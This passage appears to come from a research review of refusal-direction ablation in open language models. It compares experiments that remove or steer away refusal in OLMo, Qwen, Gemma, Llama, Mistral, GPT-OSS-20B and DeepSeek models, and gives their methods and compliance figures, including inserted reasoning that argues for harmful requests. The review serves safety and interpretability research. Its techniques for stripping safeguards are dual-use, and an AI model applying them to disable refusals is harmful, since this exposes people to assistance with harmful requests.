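In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), ablation reduced OLMo-3 7B's refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its moral judgement score (0.73 with ablation, 0.75 without). This gives some support to the view that recognition of harm is separate from refusal. However, the study also found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal for harm and uses little of the model's broader moral information. The model could therefore lose some of that harm signal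 and still judge moral questions well.

Three other papers use different methods to separate recognition from refusal. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, propose one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out refusal, though their experiments mainly measure how well safeguards can be defeated. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each activation through the same layers several times. With only one pass, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but only 16% of its refusal, by the paper's measure. Ifebi and colleagues found that in some languages they could still read harmfulness from a model's activations just before the reply, even though the model mostly complied.

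### From a harm signal to a warning

Suppose a model can open its reply with a refusal, a warning or a plain answer. The refusal signal sets the score for a refusal, the harm signal sets the score for a warning, and a plain answer always scores 2. The model converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of all three.

| State of the model | Refusal signal | Harm signal | Refuses | Warns | Answers plainly |
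|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5 | 3 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Refusal signal ablated | 0 | 3 | 4% | 71% | 26% |
| Both signals absent | 0 | 0 | 11% | 11% | 79% |

The chance of a warning rises from 11% to 71% although the harm signal stays at 3. Warnings can therefore become much more common after ablation without any self-repair, because the model no longer refuses first. For a real model to behave like this, five things have to happen:

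1. The activations on the request's tokens distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have shown this in many models, and the steering results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the distinction.
2. The distinction survives the removal of the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer showed this in small models.
3. The information reaches the tokens of the reply. Attention allows this. *HARC* (2026) proposes that recognition persists while a model writes its reply to a successful jailbreak, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found harmfulness still readable during written reasoning in six Qwen models. Both concern models with their refusal direction in place, so for ablated models this step is an inference.
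4. The information makes a warning or legal caveat more likely. This is also an inference. Khindkar and Povarova made Gemma 2 use more words about danger, but the direction they added mixes harm with refusal.
5. The harm signal, or a warning the model has already written, makes the rest of the reply more cautious. After writing that forged notes are illegal, for example, the model might describe what such notes contain instead of writing one. There is the least evidence for this step, and a vague reply could also come from lack of knowledge.

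The third and fourth steps are the weak part of the argument, since a signal that researchers can read may have no influence on the reply. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) gives an example from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers removed the directions that distinguished harmful inputs, and the models still gave safe replies. Removing the difference in means had about as much effect as a random intervention, so the signal they had found apparently wasn't what kept the replies safe.

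The harmfulness direction caused refusals when Zhao and colleagues added it to Llama 3, so it could be a second refusal direction, which would fit the several-directions view. On the separate-recognition view, it should cause refusals mainly by activating the refusal direction. Adding it to a model whose refusal direction is already ablated should then produce warnings but few refusals. If it is a second refusal direction, the model should still refuse.

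### Disclaimers as habits of wording

A rival explanation is that disclaimers are habits of wording. Articles about medicines tell readers to consult a doctor, legal websites state that they don't offer legal advice, and developers' example replies often include similar caveats. A model could learn to attach such caveats to certain subjects, whether or not a request is harmful. For example, a chat model may tell someone who wants to contest a parking fine to consult a lawyer. If disclaimers are habits of this kind, there is no reason to expect ablating the refusal direction to remove them.

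According to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, reported that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. Base models learn from ordinary text alone, and if a model can learn to refuse that way, it can presumably learn to add disclaimers too.

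Later work suggests that base models already have nearly all of the ability to recognise harm but only part of the refusal mechanism. Llorente-Saguer could detect harmful prompts about as well in base models as in chat models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions and found no systematic improvement in how well harm could be read from the activations. However, the MLP layers' response to harmful requests grew stronger in all 18 pairs, and the median share of this response that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

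In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base model's refusal-like direction and the chat model's refusal direction. That is about twice the level expected by chance for comparable directions, so later training seems to have created most of the final direction. Ablating the final direction would remove a fairly late addition and leave the older recognition of harm in place, as the separate-recognition view holds. But it would also leave any habits of wording the model learned from ordinary text.

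*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers some support for the habit account. It reports how Gemma 2 9B refused harmful requests when steered with directions from different kinds of refusal. With a direction from questions that treat the model as a person, all refusals cited the model's own limitations. With one from incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear. The wording of a refusal can therefore change a great deal while the harmfulness of the request stays the same. The paper also reports sparse autoencoder features for legal disclaimers that were specific to requests for professional advice. These results come from models that had not undergone ablation, so they show only that subject and wording can be closely linked, not that the link explains the disclaimers left after ablation.

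### Whether the harm signal predicts warnings

If an ablated model gives warnings because it recognises harm, requests with a stronger harm signal should draw more warnings, even among requests on the same subject. If the warnings are habits, they should depend on subject and phrasing, so a harmless question about how employers check doctors' notes should draw nearly as many as a request to forge one.

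An experimenter could measure the harm signal at the last instruction token of each request, let the ablated model reply, and have a judge who can't see the measurements label the warnings. But the subject of the requests could by itself produce a correlation between the signal and the warnings. For example, 40 of 50 medical requests might draw a warning but only 10 of 50 requests about computers, and the medical requests might have a stronger harm signal on average. The signal would then predict warnings across all 100 requests. But if, within each subject, the 25 requests with the strongest signal drew as many warnings as the other 25, the subject would explain the whole correlation.

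The analysis should also include the requests that the model still refuses. If the strongest harm signals lead to refusals, leaving those requests out would hide part of the signal's effect. Researchers could also add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests in the ablated model. If the model then gave warnings on subjects that don't normally get them, habit would be a poor explanation.

Zhao and colleagues, Llorente-Saguer and Reblitz-Richardson do not report this test. Zhao and colleagues measured the harm signal but counted refusals by phrase matching, and Llorente-Saguer measured the signal in edited models but only on prompts. There is therefore much better evidence that the signal survives than that it is connected to warnings.

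## Why some models keep more refusal than others

After similar edits, some models refuse almost no harmful requests, while others refuse nearly as many as before. On the one-direction view, models differ because the edit is more accurate or complete in some than in others, so better edits should shrink the differences. On the several-directions view, models that spread refusal over more directions should keep more of it, and removing extra directions should have the most effect in those models. On the compensation view, the models that keep the most refusal should be the ones whose later layers respond most strongly to the ablation. The separate-recognition view is mainly about the wording of responses. On this view, models that have stopped refusing should still differ in how often they give warnings, depending on how well they recognise harm.

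Two models that represent refusal in the same way can still keep different amounts of it after an edit. Suppose each has one refusal direction and refuses when the signal along it is above 2. A harmful request produces a signal of 6 in one model and 12 in the other. An imperfect edit that removes 75% of the signal leaves 1.5 in the first model, which complies, and 3 in the second, which refuses. Both models refused the request before the edit, so their original refusal rates would not have predicted the difference.

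### The system prompt in Llama 2 and Qwen

Arditi and colleagues found some of the largest early differences when they tested six edited models, all now old, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of replies that HarmBench's classifier labelled harmful after the edit, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
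|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave a harmful reply to only 7 of the 159 requests, but the other 152 replies were not all refusals. They could include deflections, vague answers and failed attempts to comply. The same is true of the roughly one in five Qwen replies that the classifier did not judge harmful.

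The system prompt lowered the share of harmful replies by 54 to 59 percentage points in the three Llama models. In the Qwen models, it made little difference or slightly raised the share. This may be partly because Llama 2's prompt contains safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. A model can still follow an instruction to refuse after ablation.

But the content of the prompt did not seem to be the whole explanation, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 and Qwen may respond differently to system-level instructions in general. Testing both families with the same prompts, including a neutral one of similar length, would help separate these explanations. Llama 2's safety guidelines should also restore refusal in Qwen if their content is what matters, but should have much less effect on Qwen if Llama 2 is just more sensitive to system prompts.

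The families also differ in their safety training. Llama 2's developers used preference optimisation, while Qwen's used ordinary fine-tuning. This difference could explain why one family responds more to its system prompt, and a comparison of only two families can't rule this out.

### Older and newer releases

Young gave every model the same one-line system prompt, which contained no safety guidelines, so the system prompt cannot explain differences in refusal between models. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs on 972 harmful requests that were not used to make the edits, and classified the replies with WildGuard. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before and after a plain difference-in-means edit.

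| Older and newer release | Older model | Newer model | Newer minus older, after edit | Adjusted for the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 47.4 | 89.9 → 74.3 | +26.9 | +13.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 73.8 | 89.3 → 90.1 | +16.4 | +15.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 33.5 | 84.1 → 68.3 | +34.8 | +34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 32.8 | 73.6 → 28.5 | −4.3 | −22.2 |
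| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 20.6 | 88.5 → 54.6 | +34.1 | +17.7 |

Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. The last column subtracts the difference between the two unedited models, because a newer model that refused more before the edit would probably also refuse more after it. In the smaller Qwen pair, this initial difference accounts for about half of the 34-point gap.

These levels are much higher than the 1% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-3 8B, but the models, requests and edits were all different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Young also limited how much an edit could change the model's response to harmless requests. Young's figures are therefore upper bounds on how much refusal would remain after a more aggressive edit, and the limit may have affected some models more than others.

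Young also averaged the results of several edits that remove one or more directions. On this average, newer releases kept more refusal than their predecessors by 5 points in Gemma, 11 in the larger Qwen pair, 17 in the smaller Qwen pair and 37 in OLMo, while the newer Mistral Small kept 1 point less. After adjustment for refusal in the unedited models, the difference was close to zero in both Qwen pairs and −19 points in Mistral Small, but still +36 in OLMo.

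Repeated runs on the same model can differ by many points, so most of these increases could be due to chance. Young modelled this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than the variation in both. The adjusted fall in Mistral Small was too, but Young added that adjustment after stating the original hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence. These results are not good evidence for the general claim that newer models resist the removal of refusal directions.

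### What changed in OLMo

The OLMo pair is the most informative because the two models are so similar. They refused almost the same share of requests before the edit. Both have about 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, so size is not a plausible explanation for the difference in remaining refusal. The newer model limits attention in most layers to the latest 4,096 tokens, but a short request and a reply of at most 512 tokens fit easily within that limit.

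A change in training is therefore the most likely cause, although it isn't clear what changed inside the model. Young mentions Labunets's finding that more varied refusal openings made ablation less effective in a small OLMo model, but did not measure whether this had happened in the newer release. The newer model might also have a stronger signal along a single direction, as in the example of 6 and 12. Measuring the refusal margin before and after the edit would help distinguish these possibilities.

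Leakage through output normalisation does not seem to explain the OLMo result. In the one edit that Young corrected for this leakage, the difference between the two models fell only from 61 to 57 points.

The choice of judge is another concern, because WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer. The training data for both OLMo models include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset released with WildGuard. But with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the average increase was 32 points instead of 37, so most of the increase doesn't depend on WildGuard.

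Still, a public edit left the newer OLMo model refusing only 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% after the most effective of Young's four main edits. The public edit changed the model's ordinary replies more, but the model's average score on capability tests stayed within a point of the original.

### Differences between requests

An average over all requests can hide large differences between kinds of request. Of Young's 972 requests, 772 came from public benchmarks and 200 from a collection of requests for malicious code. The newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on the code requests but 7 points less on the public ones. In OLMo, the increase was 45 points on the public requests and 5 on the code requests.

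The several-directions view can explain this if an edit removes the direction for one kind of request more completely than the direction for another. But before any edit, the newer Gemma model already refused 27 percentage points more of the code requests than its predecessor, so a stronger signal for malicious code along a single direction could also explain part of the difference.

The counting method can also distort comparisons between models. Among the edited models' replies that reached the length limit, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 17.7 percentage points higher than WildGuard did. Among replies that ended earlier, its rate was 1.2 points lower. A model that writes long answers with late disclaimers could therefore appear to keep more refusal than one that writes short answers. Across eight publicly shared edits, the refusal rate was 22.9% by phrase matching and 6.4% by WildGuard.

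### Small models in which one direction was not enough

In an informal experiment, seven small models seemed to fall into two distinct groups. The experimenter estimated refusal directions from requests that differed in intent but not in subject, and looked for the direction whose removal worked best in each model. A DeepSeek model scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance, and the table shows the approximate average scores.

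| Model | Compliance after removing one direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% |

The refusal directions estimated at different later layers were nearly the same in Qwen-1.8B, but in Llama-3.2-1B only those from neighbouring layers were similar. The experimenter took this as a sign that the smaller Llama models spread refusal over several dimensions, and tested the idea by removing directions from several layers together.

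On a larger set of 500 requests, removing three directions instead of one raised compliance from 25% to 37% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 26% to 34% in Llama-3.2-3B. With five directions removed, compliance was 30% in the 1B model and 37% in the 3B model. Some increase is expected if refusal depends on several directions, but these increases close only a small part of the gap with Qwen. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong extra directions, or something else may account for most of the difference.

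The refusal direction may have been estimated less accurately in the smaller Llama models. Work by Petrov and by Foo and Lee suggests that matching the subjects of harmful and harmless requests can weaken the estimated direction. The experimenter found that matching made little difference, but reported this check only for Qwen-1.8B. Vague or incompetent answers, which would be unsurprising from models this small, could also account for some of the low compliance.

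### A comparison of 24 models

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. Their employer, a security company, wanted a model that would help with authorised security testing, so they estimated the refusal directions from cybersecurity requests. They edited at most 30% of each model's layers and used phrase matching to count refusals of 360 harmful requests from public benchmarks.

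Refusal did not fall at all in Mistral Large, but it fell by about 48 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model. Damage to the models is unlikely to explain the falls, since scores on a general knowledge test dropped by no more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of the rankings conflict with other experiments. Hadetskyi and colleagues ranked Llama-3.2-1B and 3B among the most easily edited models, although both still complied poorly in the informal experiment. They also found that refusal in Mistral Small fell by less than 1 point, but Young used a plain difference-in-means edit to lower refusal in a slightly later version from 73.6% to 28.5%.

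The edits, requests and scoring methods all differed, so both results could be right. "Resistant" is not a fixed property of a model. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that other tools can remove refusal from the models they classify as resistant, though these tools remove it across all subjects, not just cybersecurity.

In their tests of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, the drop in refusal depended heavily on the test requests. After the same edit, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test set, but only from 88% to 51% on the public benchmarks. They report that edited models complied less as requests differed more from those used to estimate the direction.

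They also compared directions estimated separately for each subject in five models. The directions for violence and illegal goods had a cosine similarity of 0.94, while the direction for cybersecurity had similarities of only 0.56 to 0.70 with the others. This fits the several-directions view, but the one-direction view can also explain it. The researchers subtracted the same average over harmless requests for every subject, so each direction would contain the subject as well as refusal.

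### Size, safety training and architecture

The evidence that larger models keep more refusal is weak. Without a system prompt, the two larger Llama 2 models gave fewer harmful replies than the 7B model, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. In the informal experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost more refusal than the smaller 1B and 3B models. Hadetskyi and colleagues measured a fall of 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, a gap that a gradual effect of size can't easily explain.

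To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to take several models trained by the same method on the same data and edit each one several times. The Qwen3 series is a reasonable starting point, but with only one edit per model, researchers can't tell an effect of size from an edit that happened to work badly.

Hadetskyi and colleagues consider a model's safety training the best predictor of how much refusal it keeps. The median fall in refusal was about 30 points among models trained mainly with direct preference optimization. They report falls of 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but they also list Qwen3-8B as a GRPO model, and its refusal fell by 38.9 points. All the GRPO models were Qwen3 models, so the effect of GRPO can't be separated from the effects of anything else Qwen's developer did differently.

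*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) offers better evidence that training matters. It compares versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different combinations of safety data. The version that kept the most refusal had been trained on several kinds of safety data and still refused most harmful requests after the edit. Versions with narrower safety training lost much more of their refusal. Size and architecture can't explain the difference because they were the same in every version.

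The test used only 50 harmful requests per model, with ChatGPT-5 as the judge, so small differences between versions are unreliable. The test also doesn't show whether the better training created more refusal directions or strengthened one. To find out, researchers could measure the refusal margin in each version and test whether removing extra directions has more effect in the versions that kept more refusal.

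Some of the evidence that architecture matters comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that these models lost less refusal on average than ordinary ones, and suggested that the subnetworks might hold a wider variety of concepts. But the two groups' results overlapped heavily, and the mixture-of-experts models were also mostly larger.

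A direct test would require training two model designs on the same data, which takes a lot of compute. An easier test would check only whether the design makes a weight edit less complete, by comparing the edit with ablation of the same direction in the residual stream. If two models kept different amounts of refusal after the weight edit but not after the ablation, their architectures probably affected how completely the edit worked rather than how the models represent refusal.

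### Errors in the edit

Errors in the edit can be large enough to change which of two models appears to keep more refusal. Young found that after the plain difference-in-means edit, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of requests and Qwen3.8-27B refused 74.3%. With an optimisation method that doesn't estimate a direction, Gemma refused 0.6% and Qwen 40.4%.

The difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B clearly failed, since the original model refused 89.3%. A few coordinates with unusually large values might have dominated the estimate, which is how another researcher explained a similar failure in Gemma 3. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 3 in the refusal coordinate and, by chance, by 10 in an unrelated one. The estimated direction then points mostly along the unrelated coordinate, and ablating it from an activation with 3 in the refusal coordinate and 0 in the other leaves about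 92% of the refusal value.

This would fit the one-direction view, but Young did not test the explanation. Both Gemma models also have unusually large factors in their output normalisation, so they alone don't explain why the edit failed in Gemma 4 but not in Gemma 2.

The choice of layers to edit can also affect how much refusal remains. Hadetskyi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing layers and found that refusal fell by as much as 70 points more with one than with the other in the same model. An apparent difference between models can also disappear when the same procedure is repeated. In Young's smaller Qwen pair, the newer model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one in the first run of the optimisation method, but no more than the older one in the second.

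To separate errors in the edit from differences between models, researchers should estimate several refusal directions for each model, each from a different set of requests, and repeat the edit with each direction. If the lowest residual refusal in one model was still above the highest in another, a bad estimate would be unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers could then measure self-repair in both models and count their warnings separately, which neither Young nor Hadetskyi and colleagues did.

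## Whether written reasoning restores refusal

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another way to reach a refusal after their refusal direction is removed. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the model uses what it has already written as input while writing the rest. If the model writes "Forging a medical note is fraud, so I should decline", that sentence can influence the answer.

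Directional ablation leaves the model's written reasoning in its context. When the model processes a word it has written, such as "fraud", its layers compute new activations from that word, and ablation removes only the component along r̂. The other components could still lead to a refusal. Self-repair, by contrast, happens within a single forward pass and needs no written text.

Wang and colleagues found that the direction for safety refusals had little effect when they instructed a model to refuse everything. A written decision such as "I should decline" might work like such an instruction, but they did not test this.

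Experimenters usually keep the refusal direction ablated while the model writes its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore restore refusal only if the model still writes a judgement against the request and that judgement changes its answer.

### How much the reasoning affects the answer

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) first studied four models without any ablation. Three (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) are distilled models, which learned to reason largely by imitating a bigger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, and its training explicitly taught it to recall safety policies in its reasoning and apply them.

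For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers generated five passages of reasoning, then five answers after each passage. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and a specific, convincing answer 1. If the reasoning determines how the model answers, the five answers that follow one passage should have similar scores, even when scores differ between passages.

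Answers to the same request varied less when they also followed the same passage. The average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in the DeepSeek Llama model, from 0.230 to 0.118 in the DeepSeek Qwen model, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

Part of this fall is a statistical artefact. The standard deviation of five scores tends to be smaller than that of 25, especially when one outcome is rare, and in extreme cases this alone can cut the average by more than half. But it can't account for the fall in GPT-OSS-20B. The effect is also clear for some individual requests. For one, three of GPT-OSS-20B's passages led to a refusal every time and the other two led to full compliance every time. The passages differed only because of random sampling, so they must have caused the difference in the answers.

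In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, written for the same request about identity theft, led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the requests behind both findings because their outcomes depended on the reasoning, so the findings don't describe typical requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused most harmful requests whatever it wrote first.

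### Ablation in four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues then estimated two refusal directions for each model. For the first, they compared requests the model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered, averaging activations over the template tokens at the end of the prompt. For the second, they compared passages of reasoning that always led to refusal with passages that always led to compliance, averaging over every token of the reasoning. Both groups in each comparison came from harmful or borderline requests, whereas the usual method compares harmful requests with everyday ones.

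Each direction was ablated at every layer and every token. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on 24 requests that all four models had refused. It also shows the share of 487 test requests that each model refused before and after ablation.

| Model | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Score, reasoning direction | Refused before | Refused after, end-of-prompt direction | Refused after, reasoning direction |
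|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Ablation clearly increased harmful compliance in all four models. But the refusal rates in the last two columns make the removal look more complete than it was, because a request counted as refused only if its answers averaged below 0.4. If a model refused half the time and complied fully the other half, the request would average 0.5 and count as not refused. The scores on the 24 requests are more informative, and most are well below 1. The shortfall could come from refusals, deflections, vague answers or reasoning that never finished, since an unfinished passage scored 0.

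Unfinished reasoning was a serious problem in one case. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs incomplete, some because the reasoning had turned into loops or gibberish. The outputs that finished averaged about 0.94, so nearly all the refusal was gone from them. Ablating the reasoning direction left the model mostly intact, with only 4.1% of outputs incomplete, but it removed much less refusal, and the finished outputs averaged about 0.54.

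The choice of direction mattered most in the DeepSeek Llama model, where the score was 0.29 with the end-of-prompt direction and 0.89 with the reasoning direction. A direction taken before the reasoning starts may miss a refusal that forms later. *First Token Matters* (2026) gives this some support, finding that at the start of reasoning the last layers suppressed words such as "Sorry" and favoured words such as "Okay", whether or not the model went on to refuse. But the end-of-prompt direction was better in the other three models, so refusal probably doesn't form at the same point in all four.

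Ablating the reasoning direction also made the models worse at ordinary reasoning. Scores on most of the mathematics, science and general reasoning tests fell by 5% to 30% relative to the unedited model. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in these models than in ordinary chat models.

Another possible explanation is that a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long output. If an edit caused an error once in every 10,000 tokens on average, about 1% of 100-token replies would contain one, compared with 39% of 5,000-token reasoning traces. A fair comparison would test an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model on tasks that need equally long outputs.

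The published examples also suggest that recognition of harm can survive in the reasoning. When asked for help with blackmail after ablation, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that this might be a crime and that the answer should include legal warnings. It opened its answer with such a warning and then complied. The separate-recognition view predicts this behaviour, and here the written reasoning connects the recognition to the disclaimer. But this is one hand-picked example, and StrongREJECT instructs the judge to ignore disclaimers in most kinds of answer, so its scores don't show how common disclaimers were.

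### Fixed, absent and rewritten reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) varied the written reasoning and the intervention separately to find out what the text itself contributes. They used the DeepSeek Llama model and 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused. They steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction at one layer, instead of ablating the direction.

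| Reasoning the model reads | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

All the steered results in the table use a direction taken from the end of the instruction. With the original reasoning, a direction taken from the end of the reasoning did about as well, at 43%.

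The judge was a version of Llama Guard, which agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 replies. Phrase matching agreed on only 68% and missed nearly two thirds of the refusals. The judge's errors could easily explain the difference between 39% and 43%, but probably not the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94%.

Yang and colleagues infer that the activations and the reasoning text carry two parallel refusal signals. Changing only the activations produced 39% compliance, changing only the text produced 48%, and changing both produced 94%. Even if the two changes had worked on completely different instructions, they would have accounted for only 87 instructions, so at least seven seem to have needed both. Errors by the judge could explain a number that small, but each change alone still failed on more than half the instructions.

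They also claim that the reasoning actively counteracts steering, partly by rebuilding the refusal signal. The evidence for this is weaker. The original reasoning was written before steering began, so it can't have been a response to it. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, and so had a chance to restore refusal, it complied with 94% of the instructions.

Yang and colleagues also do not report how often the model complied with neither reasoning nor steering, so the 70% figure lacks a baseline. If the model complied with 30% of the instructions in that condition, much of the rise from 39% to 70% would come from skipping the reasoning, not from steering working better without it. The reasoning would still contribute to refusal, but there would be no reason to think that it counteracts steering in particular.

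### Conflicting results on GPT-OSS-20B

Reblitz-Richardson also tried to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B and concluded that no single direction was enough. A direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4% of held-out refusals into coherent compliance, and one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

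It is hard to reconcile this with the average scores of 0.56 and 0.52 that Yamaguchi and colleagues reported for the same model. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 24 refused by all four models, and a wider set of 487 | Held-out refusals from varied categories, number not stated |
| Source of directions | End of prompt, average over reasoning | End of prompt, last reasoning token, average over reasoning |
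| Layer of the direction | 15 or 19, of 24 | Not stated |
| Where ablated | Every layer and token | Not stated for this model |
| Scoring | Average StrongREJECT score | Share of refusals reversed, judge not stated |
| Damaged outputs | Unfinished reasoning scores 0 | Coherence filter excludes them, criterion not stated |

Incoherent answers, which the filter would have excluded, are probably not the main reason for the higher scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues already gave unfinished reasoning a score of 0, and StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing answers. With the end-of-prompt direction, about 60% of outputs finished and scored highly. The filter would have had to reject nearly all of these to bring the figure down to 4%.

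The two experiments also differ in which direction broke the model's outputs when removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw many broken outputs with the end-of-prompt direction and few with the direction averaged over the reasoning, while Reblitz-Richardson saw incoherence with the averaged direction. A stricter filter could lower one set of success rates, but it wouldn't reverse this pattern. The directions, or the way the experimenters removed them, must have been different.

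The judge could explain a smaller part of the gap. Yamaguchi and colleagues used an unedited copy of GPT-OSS-20B to score all the answers, including those from its own ablated version. On 200 outputs, its scores differed only slightly from GPT-4o-mini's. The team also used some of the test requests to choose the layer for each direction, which may have raised the scores slightly.

The effect of removing the refusal direction can depend heavily on how much of the network the removal covers. On OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the direction from the weights lowered refusal from 57.5% to zero, but projecting it out of the activations at a single layer raised refusal from 62% to 78%. Under the single-layer intervention, 33 of 100 requests changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed from refusal to compliance, all with coherent text. If the GPT-OSS-20B ablation covered less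 of the network than the one by Yamaguchi and colleagues, that could explain much of the conflict between their results, but the published details are not enough to tell whether it did.

Results for the DeepSeek Llama model conflict in a similar way. With a direction from the end of the prompt and new reasoning, Yang and colleagues got 94% compliance, while Yamaguchi and colleagues got an average score of only 0.29. One team subtracted a direction computed from harmful and everyday requests, and the other ablated a direction computed entirely from harmful and borderline ones. The scoring differed too. The finding that "one direction" fails in a reasoning model may therefore have more to do with the method than the model. Resolving the conflict over GPT-OSS-20B would require ablating both sets of directions in the same way and scoring responses to the same requests with the same judge.

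Both experiments show that text can change GPT-OSS-20B's answers. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that called harmless requests harmful, and the model refused all seven of them. When the inserted reasoning defended harmful requests, the model complied with six of ten, and with five of the same ten in a repeat. These numbers don't show that text is better at causing refusal than at removing it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) warns in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that such comparisons are unreliable when one group starts at its maximum, and the model started out refusing the harmful requests every time.

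It is less clear how the inserted text works. As the text's case for compliance got stronger, the activations moved along the refusal direction towards compliance. But they moved as far along about one in five random directions, so the movement wasn't specific to refusal.

### What this means for the four explanations

Written reasoning also contributes to refusal, but this doesn't establish a second refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when its signal along r̂ is above 2. The request contributes 4, and rereading the original reasoning adds another 4 along the same direction. Subtracting 5 leaves 3, so the model refuses. Without the reasoning, the same subtraction leaves −1, and the model complies. A single direction can therefore produce the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. Ablating r̂ at every token would set both contributions to zero, so their results don't show whether the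 text would restore refusal after ablation.

Yamaguchi and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence for the several-directions view, because they did ablate at every token and some safety behaviour apparently remained. The directions they estimated from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning had low cosine similarity, and in the DeepSeek Llama model one worked far better than the other. But a bad estimate of a single direction could also explain these results. Averages over the reasoning reflect its subject and style as well as refusal, so the two estimates would differ even if refusal had only one direction.

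The evidence gives little support to the compensation view, which predicts that a model would tend to rebuild refusal in newly written reasoning. The DeepSeek Llama model mostly did not do so under steering. GPT-OSS-20B would be a better test because its developers trained it to reason about safety policies. If it still cites those policies in its reasoning after ablation and then refuses, the separate-recognition view would explain its judgement of the request, and rereading that reasoning would explain how the judgement leads to a refusal.

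### Separating rereading from redundancy in the network

When an ablated reasoning model still refuses, the refusal could come from its written judgement or from other directions that would produce a refusal without it. To tell these apart, an experimenter could start with 100 requests that the model still refuses after ablation at every layer and token. With the ablation still on, the model would answer each request again after reading one of three passages:

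- its own reasoning, unchanged
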